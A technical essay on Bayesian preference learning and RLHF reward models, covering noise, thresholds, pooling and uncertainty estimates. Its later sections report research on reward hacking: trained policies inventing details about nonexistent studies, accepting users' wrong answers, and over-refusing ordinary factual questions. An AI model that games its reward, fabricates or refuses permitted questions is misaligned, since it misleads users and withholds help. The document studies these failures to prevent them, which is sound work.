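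Even if we knew the curve, we could not tell from choices alone whether two gaps in utility are equal. Suppose three options have Bradley–Terry worths of 9, 3 and 1. The first beats the second 75% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. On the utility scale, which is the logarithm of worth, the two gaps are equal. On the worth scale, the first gap is three times the second. Both scales predict the same choices, because the probability of a choice can be calculated from either the difference in utility or the ratio of worths. We call the gaps equal only because we assume that equally reliable choices reflect equal differences in utility.

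This assumption can fail for a single person. Someone may waver between a familiar flat and an unfamiliar one because the second is hard to judge, even if one would suit her far better.

### How the prior hides the gaps

A program still reports a number for every utility because the prior fills in what the answers leave out. Suppose options A and B have independent utilities, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1. The person's answers give information only about the difference between the two utilities. Their sum is independent of that difference, so it keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 2 whatever the answers are. The standard deviation of A's utility therefore can't fall below about 0.71. If A usually wins, its posterior mean will be above zero and B's will be below. Because the prior sets the zero point, these signs don't show that the person likes A or dislikes B.

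The prior also supplies the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose a person who never errs ranks A above B above C, and the three utilities again have independent standard normal priors. The posterior means are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. If we add an option D that loses to all three, the means become 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03. The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.73 and is now wider than the gap between B and C, which is 0.59. The person has told us nothing about the size of either gap. These numbers follow from the bell shape of the prior, and repeating the questions would not change them.

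It is safest to read a posterior mean as a ranking with choice probabilities. If a decision depends on the size of a gap between utilities, we can refit the model with a different noise curve or prior and check whether the decision changes.

### When a person cannot tell two options apart

So far, Alice has always had a utility function, and her only departures from it have been random. In a model that Luce proposed in 1956, she still has a utility function but can't detect small differences in utility. She prefers x to y only if f(x) > f(y) + δ, where δ is the just noticeable difference. If the two utilities are within δ of each other, she reports that she can't tell which she prefers.

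Suppose Alice's utilities for 17, 18 and 19 degrees are 0, 0.6δ and 1.2δ, and she can't notice differences smaller than δ. She prefers 19 to 17, but can't distinguish 18 from either of them. This violates negative transitivity, which would require her to prefer 19 to 18 or 18 to 17. A utility function can represent her preferences with a threshold, but not on its own.

Benavoli and Azzimonti turn this into a likelihood with two kinds of factor:

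- For "x is better", the factor is 1 if f(x) − f(y) > δ, and 0 otherwise.
- For "I can't tell", it is 1 if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The second kind of answer limits the size of a difference in utility, which an error-free preference never does. Utilities are then measured in units of the threshold δ, so the answers give some information about the kernel's amplitude.

Benavoli and Azzimonti put the original 19 questions to a simulated Alice with δ = 0.025. She gave 17 preferences but could not say whether she preferred 15 or 19 degrees, or 19 or 21, the two pairs that the noisy Alice got wrong in their probit example. The fitted model gave a high probability that she prefers 20 degrees to 18, whereas the strict model had left this uncertain after the same questions. Different kernel settings may explain part of that gain. After 40 questions, the model also gave a high probability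 that she cannot say whether she prefers 13 or 18 degrees, which is useful if heating is expensive.

The strict thresholds would fail after a single slip, so a practical version needs noise as well. One natural choice is

P(x ≻ y | f) = Φ((f(x) − f(y) − δ)/s),

with the same formula for y ≻ x and the remaining probability for "I can't tell". If the utilities are equal and δ = s, Alice chooses each option 16% of the time and can't tell 68% of the time. A program that forces a choice turns those reports into coin tosses.

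### When a person wants several things

Alice might judge a temperature by how well it suits both relaxing and exercise. If she adds the two up, their sum is an ordinary utility function and the standard model applies. But she may prefer x to y only when x is better for both, and otherwise report a conflict. With two utility functions f₁ and f₂, Benavoli and Azzimonti use

P(x ≻ y | f₁, f₂) = Φ((f₁(x) − f₁(y))/s) × Φ((f₂(x) − f₂(y))/s)

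P(conflict | f₁, f₂) = 1 − P(x ≻ y | f₁, f₂) − P(y ≻ x | f₁, f₂).

Let s = 1. If x is one unit better than y for both relaxing and exercise, Alice prefers x 71% of the time, prefers y 3% of the time, and reports a conflict 27% of the time. If x is one unit better for relaxing and one unit worse for exercise, she prefers each option 13% of the time and reports a conflict 73% of the time.

A conflict can look like a near tie, since Alice declines to choose in both cases. To tell them apart, we can improve one option, x. Under Luce's rule, an improvement of more than 2δ always settles a near tie. A conflict can remain after a much larger improvement if x is still worse for exercise.

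People often pick several acceptable options from a menu instead of comparing pairs. Suppose Alice keeps every option that no other option beats for all her purposes. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a 1985 theorem by Hervé Moulin that some set of utility functions explains her choices in this way if and only if three conditions hold:

- If she keeps an option from a menu, she also keeps it from any smaller menu that includes it.
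- If she keeps an option from each of two menus, she keeps it from the two combined.
- If we remove options she rejected, she does not start keeping others that she rejected.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) fits models of this kind and tests them on simulated choices. When a model has more utility functions, the answers also leave more about them undetermined. For example, the answers don't show which function is the one for relaxing.

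### When preferences go round in circles

A person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One cycle is weak evidence against a utility function, because someone who likes three options equally will produce a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. If the cycle persists when we repeat the questions, so that each option beats the next well over half the time, no single utility function with the standard noise can explain it. This could happen if different features matter in different comparisons, for example if price decides between A and B but comfort decides between C and A.

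Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, drop the utility function. Their choice probability is a logistic curve applied to g(x, y), a measure of how strongly the person prefers x to y. The only requirement is that g(x, y) = −g(y, x). They give g a Gaussian process prior with the kernel

k(x, x') k(y, y') − k(x, y') k(y, x'),

which multiplies similarities where the ordinary preference kernel adds and subtracts them. With a suitable k, it can approximate any bounded continuous g that meets the requirement.

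The drawback of this flexibility is that the model has to learn from examples what a utility function would have implied. For example, if three unrelated options have prior variances of 1, and a person with s = 1 says A ≻ B and B ≻ C, the ordinary probit model gives a 78% chance that she will choose A over C. Under the new kernel, the three comparisons are independent, so the chance stays at 50%.

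Chau and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 30 items of one, two or five hidden types, and a different utility function for each pair of types. With one type, a single utility function explains all the comparisons, and the standard model did better than the new one when there were few comparisons. With more types, the standard model's accuracy fell sharply, but the new model's did not.

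They then used four real datasets. The table gives the percentage of held-out results each method predicted correctly. The last column is for a logistic regression on the features of both items.

| Data | No utility function | Gaussian process utility | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 78 | 51 | 71 |
| Contests between flat lizards | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| American football games | 59 | 51 | 65 |
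| Citations between papers | 74 | 66 | 62 |

Chau and colleagues take these results as evidence that inconsistent preferences are everywhere. I doubt this because of the regression results in the last column. They trained the regression on every pair in both orders, so it gives the two items equal and opposite weights. This makes it a linear utility function, and its predictions are transitive. On the chameleon data, it beat the Gaussian process utility by 20 points without allowing any cycles, so something other than cycles must explain most of that model's poor result. On the football data, the regression performed best of all the methods. The citation data give the strongest support for dropping the utility function, but citations are hardly preferences, and none of the four datasets records what people said they preferred.

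Benavoli and Azzimonti advise against using the intransitive kernel by default. They argue that it is more informative and accurate to model the causes of apparent irrationality, such as noise, thresholds and conflicting aims. I find this convincing when the data are a few answers from one person, because that is when giving up transitivity does the most harm.

### Confidence in the wrong function

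All these models exist because collecting more answers does not correct the error caused by a wrong likelihood. After m answers, the log posterior is, up to a constant, the log prior plus m times the average log likelihood per answer. As m grows, that average converges, and the posterior concentrates on the function that maximises it, which is the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the person's real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The curvature of the log posterior around that function grows in proportion to m whether the fit is good or bad, so the posterior standard deviation shrinks like 1/√m while the function's distance from the truth stays the same.

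Suppose a person presses a random button 10% of the time because she isn't paying attention, and otherwise follows the probit model with s = 1. If the true difference between A and B is 2, she picks A 93% of the time instead of 98%. A probit model that ignores the lapses converges to a difference of 1.47. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.19 after 100 answers, so the true difference is still within three standard deviations, but after 10,000 answers it is about 0.019, and the true difference is about 28 standard deviations away.

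With only two options, we cannot detect this mistake from the answers, because a difference of 1.47 without lapses fits them perfectly. With more options, we can compare predicted and actual win rates. Lapses would produce more upsets between very unequal options than the model predicts. We could then replace Φ with 0.05 + 0.9Φ.

Held-out answers do not always reveal the problem. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated draughts in Alice's home by adding a fixed random disturbance, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the utility of each temperature, then generated 80 comparisons from the results. The usual probit likelihood assumes new noise in every answer, so the model fitted the disturbances as part of Alice's taste and produced a wrong utility function with far too little uncertainty. A model that included one disturbance per temperature, shared across comparisons, did much better. More answers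 from the same evening would contain the same draughts and would seem to confirm the wrong function, so we would have to ask Alice again on another day to detect the error. This was a single simulation, but the same error can occur whenever comparisons share disturbances that the model treats as independent.

Someone who only needs a ranking could ignore the inattentive person's lapses, because a wrong likelihood can still give the right order. She picks the better option more often than not, and does so more reliably when the difference in utility is larger.

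### Pooling many people

Answers from different people are harder to combine. Suppose 60% of people always choose A and gain 0.1 from having it instead of B, while the other 40% always choose B and gain 3 from having it instead of A. If we pool their answers and fit one utility function, the probit model puts A ahead by 0.25 s, because A wins 60% of the comparisons. But average utility is higher for B, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.14. With 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of the model's estimate would be only about 0.01 s.

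The fit is wrong because nobody's answers show how strongly they prefer one option to the other. If everyone instead had noise of s = 1, the first group would choose A only 54% of the time, and the second group would almost never choose it. A's overall share would fall to 32%, and the pooled model would favour B by 0.46. So the strength of people's preferences affects the pooled result only by changing how often they make mistakes.

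*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs. Here it is the group a person belongs to, but it could also be the day of the week or the criterion the person had in mind. The paper's example is an AI assistant for college applicants, trained on its users' comparisons. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

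They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the fit includes a small penalty on large utilities. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who choose a over b, and û the fitted utility function. At the best fit, the slope is zero, which gives

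Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b 1/(1 + exp(−(û(a) − û(b)))) + c û(a),

where the positive constant c comes from the penalty. The left-hand side is a's total share of wins. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every option, so a higher share of wins always means a higher fitted utility. The probit curve weights the answers differently, so the result need not hold exactly for it. It can also fail if a program chooses which pairs to ask about.

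Under the Borda count, the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. If we leave C out of the questions, the model ranks A first. The majority could also make A win by all falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive to misreport as a weakness of pooled preference learning.

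Pooling people's comparisons can also create cycles that no individual has. If one person ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An intransitive kernel would fit that pattern well, but the fit would not mean that anyone's preferences are circular.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled order does match the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. In general, though, no method can recover even the order of average utilities from such data, however many comparisons it has. In our example, if the 60% gained 3 and the 40% gained 0.1, every answer would stay the same, but A would have the higher average utility.

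One proposed method gives each option a distribution of utilities, with its own mean and variance, so an option that divides people gets a large variance. It was tested on a simulated population with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone. Above 0.8, it has utility 2a for half the people and 0 for the rest, so its average is still a. The Borda count of option 0.79 is 89%, while that of option 0.9 is only 50%. The usual method closely followed the Borda count, so it ranked the divisive options far lower than their average utility warranted. The new method correctly gave them high variances, which show a designer where people disagree but not which group should prevail.

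### One utility function per person

If we know who gave each answer, we can fit a separate utility function for each person. The difficulty is that most people answer only a few questions. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, learn the prior from other people. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current prior, compute each person's approximate posterior.
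2. Set the prior mean to the average of people's posterior means. Set the prior covariance from their remaining uncertainty plus the spread between their means.

A new person starts from this prior instead of a blank one. The data came from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, who each compared 576 pairs of sounds processed with different hearing-aid settings. The researchers left out one person at a time and predicted that person's answers. When the learned and blank priors led to different predictions, the learned prior was right more often, especially when the person had given few answers. The predictions differed less often as answers accumulated.

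This method fits a full Gaussian process for every person. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, reduce the work by assuming that people differ only in how they mix a few shared functions:

g_u(x, y) = w_u1 h₁(x, y) + w_u2 h₂(x, y) + … + w_uD h_D(x, y).

Each h has a Gaussian process prior with the ordinary preference kernel, and each person u has their own weights. Someone whose first answers resemble those of earlier users gets similar weights, so the earlier users' answers help predict the new person's preferences. The table gives test errors with 100 users and 20 training comparisons each. The last column is for the shared-function model with user features added.

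| Data | Separate models | Learned prior | Shared functions | With user features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 18.7% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Films | 21.7% | 16.8% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| UK election votes | 30.0% | 7.7% | 12.3% | 19.9% |

Sharing information helped on every dataset. The two ways of sharing were about equally accurate for sushi and films, but the shared functions took about a fifth as long to train there. User features made the predictions worse. The researchers concluded that users with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences, so a person's first few answers are a better guide than a profile. A later method, *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, also gives each user a utility function and handles datasets of up to about three million observations.

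These models would quickly separate the 60% who choose A from the 40% who choose B. They still could not detect that one group gains 0.1 in utility from its preferred option and the other gains 3, because people who always give the same answer reveal which option they prefer but not by how much.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Noisy answers do not solve this problem either. Suppose Alice prefers A by one unit of her own noise, and Bob prefers B by two units of his. If their noise scales are s₁ and s₂ on a common scale of wellbeing, Alice gains s₁ from A, Bob gains 2s₂ from B, and B is better overall only if s₁ is less than 2s₂. Their answers contain no information about the ratio s₁/s₂. Each person compares options only for themselves, so we can multiply Alice's utilities and noise by the same positive factor, and leave Bob's unchanged, without changing any choice probability.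 The example with gains of 0.1 and 3 also assumed a common scale.

One way to compare utilities across people is to assume that everyone has the same noise scale. Houlsby and colleagues fix the noise variance "without loss of generality", which is true for predicting each person's choices. But if we average the fitted functions across people, the assumption matters, because people who answer more consistently get more weight. They may care more, or they may be more attentive or know the options better. Anyone who learned of the rule could gain influence by answering more consistently.

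Another approach is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. This prevents a few people with extreme utilities from dominating, but it gives someone who hardly notices the temperature as much say as someone whose health depends on it. In the two-option example, gains of 0.1 and 3 both become 1, and A wins again. The Borda count is similar. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages each option's percentile among a person's utilities, so it usually gives less weight to very strong preferences than average utility would. They note that this hurts the low-income students in their example, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

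We could also ask people to trade the options against something they all value, such as money or time. Alice might pay £5 a month for a warmer office and Bob £20. This measures intensity, but if Bob is much richer, his £20 may matter less to him than £5 does to Alice, so we still have to decide what a pound is worth to each of them.

Some people would say that we compare how much things matter to different people all the time, and are often right. Few would doubt that being able to afford college matters more to one student than skipping an irrelevant paragraph matters to another. I think this is the best reply in clear cases, but such judgements depend on what we know about people's lives and on ethical views about what counts as a benefit. A modeller who relies on them should include them explicitly in the model, for example as a weight for each group.

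Often we do not need to compare one person's utilities with another's. A hearing aid or the heating in Alice's own home only has to suit one person, so a separate utility function for each person is enough. An office with a single thermostat needs some rule for combining preferences, and the pairwise comparisons do not determine which rule to use.

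## Consequences for reward models trained on human feedback

The closing chapter of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes training large language models as the most prominent current application of preference learning. A chatbot built on such a model has to suit millions of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons. Developers then train the language model, known as the policy, to give answers that score highly.

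### The same likelihood with a single best fit

Suppose a person prefers answer x to answer y. If f_w(x) is the score that a network with weights w gives to x, the usual training loss for this comparison is

loss = −log [1/(1 + exp(−(f_w(x) − f_w(y))))].

The expression in square brackets is the logistic likelihood. The loss is 0.13 if x scores two points higher than y, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if x scores two points lower. The total loss is minus the log of the probability of all the comparisons, so the weights that minimize it make people's choices most probable.

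A reward model treats human choices the same way as a Gaussian process model with a logistic likelihood, but it replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and the posterior with a single set of weights. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² to the total loss is equivalent to giving each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. Training then finds the peak of the posterior over the weights. The Laplace approximation starts the same way, but also measures the curvature at the peak.

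The two kinds of model are the same in one case. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a reward model that uses a fixed language model to convert an answer x into a list of numbers h(x), called an embedding. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and only the weights are learned. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the score is a Gaussian process with kernel h(x)·h(x')/λ. This is a linear kernel with features from a language model in place of temperature and humidity.

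A network can learn which features of a text matter, whereas a kernel needs a measure of similarity from the start. Networks also scale better to large datasets than Gaussian processes do. One of the datasets in *RewardUQ* has about 62,000 comparisons. If each involves two new answers, there are 124,000 options, and the kernel matrix alone would take up 123 gigabytes.

### What the single fit leaves out

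A reward model's score has no error bar. Suppose people have compared thousands of short factual answers but no poems. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel would give a poem a standard deviation close to the prior's, provided the kernel treats poems as unlike factual answers. An ordinary reward model might give the poem a score of 3.2, which would look the same as a 3.2 for a short factual answer.

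A single fit also makes it harder to choose questions, because developers can't calculate information gain without a posterior. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) approximates a posterior by applying the Laplace approximation to only the last part of a trained reward model, about 512 parameters. It then uses the posterior's uncertainty to decide which answers people should compare.

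### Why the highest score misleads

Errors in the scores matter more when the scores are used to pick the best output. Suppose 100 outputs are equally good, and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation e. The largest of 100 independent standard normal variables is 2.51 on average, so the top-scored output is overrated by about 2.5e on average, even though the mean error across all outputs is zero.

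Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, so researchers compare the two by how far each method shifts the distribution of outputs from the original policy's. They measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For best-of-n sampling, K is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

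*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit on the average reward any method can gain from a given divergence K. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The same argument works for Gaussian errors, so we can compare the limit with the overrating from best-of-n.

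| Outputs to choose from | Average overrating | Divergence (nats) | Limit for that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54e | 1.40 | 1.67e |
| 100 | 2.51e | 3.62 | 2.69e |
| 1,000 | 3.24e | 5.91 | 3.44e |
| 10,000 | 3.85e | 8.21 | 4.05e |

Usually the outputs also differ in quality. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. Selection therefore improves quality, but by only half as much as it raises the score. Any error that all 100 outputs share does no harm, because it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

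With the right prior, a posterior mean already corrects for unreliable scores. Suppose quality has prior mean 0 and variance 1. A familiar answer scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2. Dividing each score by one plus its error variance gives posterior means of 1.6 and 0.8, so the familiar answer ranks higher despite its lower raw score. This correction requires knowing which scores are unreliable, and a single best fit doesn't provide that.

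### When more optimisation makes things worse

In these Gaussian examples, selecting harder never lowers true quality, but it can do so when the errors are concentrated among the outputs that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small, exactly solved example in which a flawed score, or proxy, overrates two kinds of output that are bad but initially rare. The policy's average true reward starts at 0.31, rises to 0.67 under moderate optimisation, and falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation.

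*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxy rewards with errors in different parts of the quality range. When a proxy scores the best outputs wrongly, the policy's win rate can look acceptable at a small divergence from the reference policy but collapse at a larger one. A proxy that ranks the best outputs accurately is enough to guide training. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore poorly predicts how well it will withstand optimisation.

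Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Other researchers also use the term when the true reward merely stops rising. In most experiments the "true" reward comes from a larger or better-trained reward model, called the gold model, because asking people to judge every output would be too expensive. Such experiments can't detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share.

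### Current measurements

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models built from the same two families. Their gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. Two judges from an unrelated family agreed with it on about 85% and 86% of test pairs. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and reward model.

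The gold reward mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so there was little over-optimisation in the strict sense. The researchers attribute this to the usual penalty on divergence from the original policy. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

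These averages don't show how much behaviour changed. When the researchers asked about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, the untrained Qwen and Llama policies made up details 83% and 95% of the time. Training against the Qwen reward model, which scored invented specifics higher than honest uncertainty, raised this to 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama reward model lowered it to 17% and 30%, but those policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. All the reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

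True quality can fall substantially in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on scores from written checklists instead of a learned reward model, then tested them on a different set of medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

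The choice of reward model also matters under best-of-n sampling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three, the plain Bradley–Terry model gave the answers it chose the highest scores, but those answers got the lowest scores from the gold model.

More comparisons improve reward models, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form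 is uncertain, but the square root of the number of comparisons explained only 80.3%.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log m), doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons m to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory also implies that the permitted divergence should grow only as fast as log m. Developers who permit less divergence miss some of the possible gain, and those who permit more risk over-optimisation.

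### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. The models may start from different random initial weights or train on different samples of the comparisons. To save computation, they may share one fixed language model and differ only in a small final network.

Someone then has to turn the several scores into one reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three usual rules follow from one formula:

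cautious reward = −β log (average of exp(−reward/β)),

where β is the strength of the penalty on divergence. When β is very large, this becomes the mean of the members' scores, and when β is close to zero, it becomes their minimum. If the scores have a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose four members of an ensemble give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. Now subtract the variance divided by 2β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving the policy away from its original outputs. With β = 1, the first answer's reward falls to −0.5, so the second answer scores higher. With β = 10, the deduction is only 0.25, and the first answer scores higher. The deduction can be smaller when β is larger because the policy stays closer to its original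 outputs.

The reason for this caution is that the posterior may be wrong, especially for the outputs that policy training makes more likely. Uncertainty alone does not require it, since someone who trusts the posterior and wants only the highest expected reward would ignore the variance. The formula assumes an adversary who can shift the distribution of rewards towards low values, at a cost. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian alternative that adds variance/(2β) to the mean instead of subtracting it.

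Small ensembles estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members, and their members can make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues report that the early ensemble studies, from 2024, found less over-optimisation with cautious rules, but also failures shared by ensemble members.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the trained Qwen and Llama reward models disagreed about invented details, so an ensemble of the two could have flagged them. But neither model scored responses much lower for accepting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, although the gold reward for such responses was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Because both models made this mistake, their agreement would have wrongly suggested that the scores were reliable.

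*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its starting point while it learns from stored data can increase reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) when the policy later learns from its own new outputs. The study concerns reasoning models and one kind of failure, in which the policy produces outputs unlike the training data.

### Laplace approximations on the weights

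A full Laplace approximation needs the curvature for every pair of weights, which is impossible for a network with billions of them. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the approximation only to the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to a language model. LoRA trains these matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the resulting uncertainty reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling.

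The approximation is simpler still when only the final weighted sum is uncertain. For each comparison, let δ be the winner's embedding minus the loser's, and let p be the predicted probability of the observed choice. The curvature matrix and the standard deviation of a score are

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ

standard deviation(x) = √(h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x)).

The score of an answer is therefore uncertain if its embedding points in a direction that the comparisons have not covered. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors p(1 − p). These factors are at most ¼, so leaving them out treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as under the logistic model, and a scaling factor has to compensate.

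*RewardUQ* compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce varied scores. It used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to about 273,000 comparisons. No method was best in every case. Starting from a language model already tuned to judge answers often mattered more than the choice of method, particularly for the two methods that keep the embeddings fixed. In the cases examined closely, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average.

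The experiments tested the models on a fixed benchmark and left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. The results therefore don't show whether the error bars widen when a policy finds an output that exploits the reward model.

### Does the uncertainty hold far from the data?

With a stationary kernel, such as the squared exponential, the covariance between two options depends only on the distance between them and falls to zero as they move apart. Far from all the compared options, the posterior mean and standard deviation return to their prior values, so an output can't get a high expected score merely by being unusual.

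We can apply such a kernel to language-model embeddings. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) does this for chemistry, with measured results instead of preferences. The embeddings stay fixed, and the Gaussian process learns only its kernel parameters, its mean and the noise. According to the paper, this works poorly if the embeddings don't place chemically similar inputs close together. Preference models have the same problem. If an invented citation has almost the same embedding as a real one, the Gaussian process will be about as certain of its prediction for the invented one as for the real one.

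The other approach is to let the network learn the features, but this may remove the warning that a high standard deviation gives. Suppose the squared-exponential kernel has a prior standard deviation of 1, and we know the utility of one answer exactly. The utility of an output three length-scales away has a correlation of only 0.01 with that answer's utility, so its standard deviation stays very close to 1. If training changes the features so that the same output is half a length-scale away, the correlation rises to 0.88 and the standard deviation falls to 0.47. Training on comparisons rewards features that predict people's choices, and the loss does not penalize the network for discarding differences that have not yet affected those choices.

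A weighted sum of features can also fail by favouring extreme outputs, even when the score includes a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one output has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Another output whose embedding points in the same direction but is five times as long has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. A typical cautious score, the mean minus two standard deviations, is 1 for the first output and 5 for the second. Subtracting half the variance instead limits the problem, because the variance grows with the square of the embedding's length. Networks that keep their embeddings at a similar length also limit it.

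Prediction intervals based on held-out data can also fail on inputs unlike that data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 points and a long answer full of buzzwords and bold type 20. A common training method then subtracts the four scores' mean, 9, and divides by their standard deviation. The good answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training pushes the policy towards the latter.

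Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each reward, and they use held-out answers to make the ranges wide enough to contain the required share of rewards. Training then gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three datasets. However, the coverage guarantee assumes that new answers are statistically similar to the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning changes the answers, so the guarantee no longer applies once the policy has changed enough, which is when it would be most useful.

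For now, the best argument for stationary kernels is mathematical. It would be more convincing if someone trained a policy against a reward model with a stationary kernel and measured whether the model's error bars grew along with its errors.

### Disagreement between people is a different kind of uncertainty

Some reward models output both a mean and a spread for each answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this with two output layers and trains both on ordinary comparisons. If the spread describes how much people's opinions vary, more data will not make it disappear, unlike the error bars discussed so far, which reflect limited data and shrink as comparisons accumulate.

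In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026), Fang, Han and colleagues study a model in which each answer's utility varies between judgements, with its own mean and standard deviation. As with an ordinary utility function, comparisons alone don't determine the zero point or scale. The researchers set both by adding two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds. Each answer gets a label showing whether it falls below both, between them or above both.

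Let the thresholds be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the probabilities that the answer exceeds each threshold. Then

standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + z₁ × standard deviation.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that exceeds the lower one 97.7% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.

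The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly on the RewardBench benchmark, for a language model with 3 billion parameters and two of the four training sets. The range in the last column covers three sources of anchor labels.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread, no anchors | With two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7 | 73.2 | 78.4–82.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.9–83.8 |

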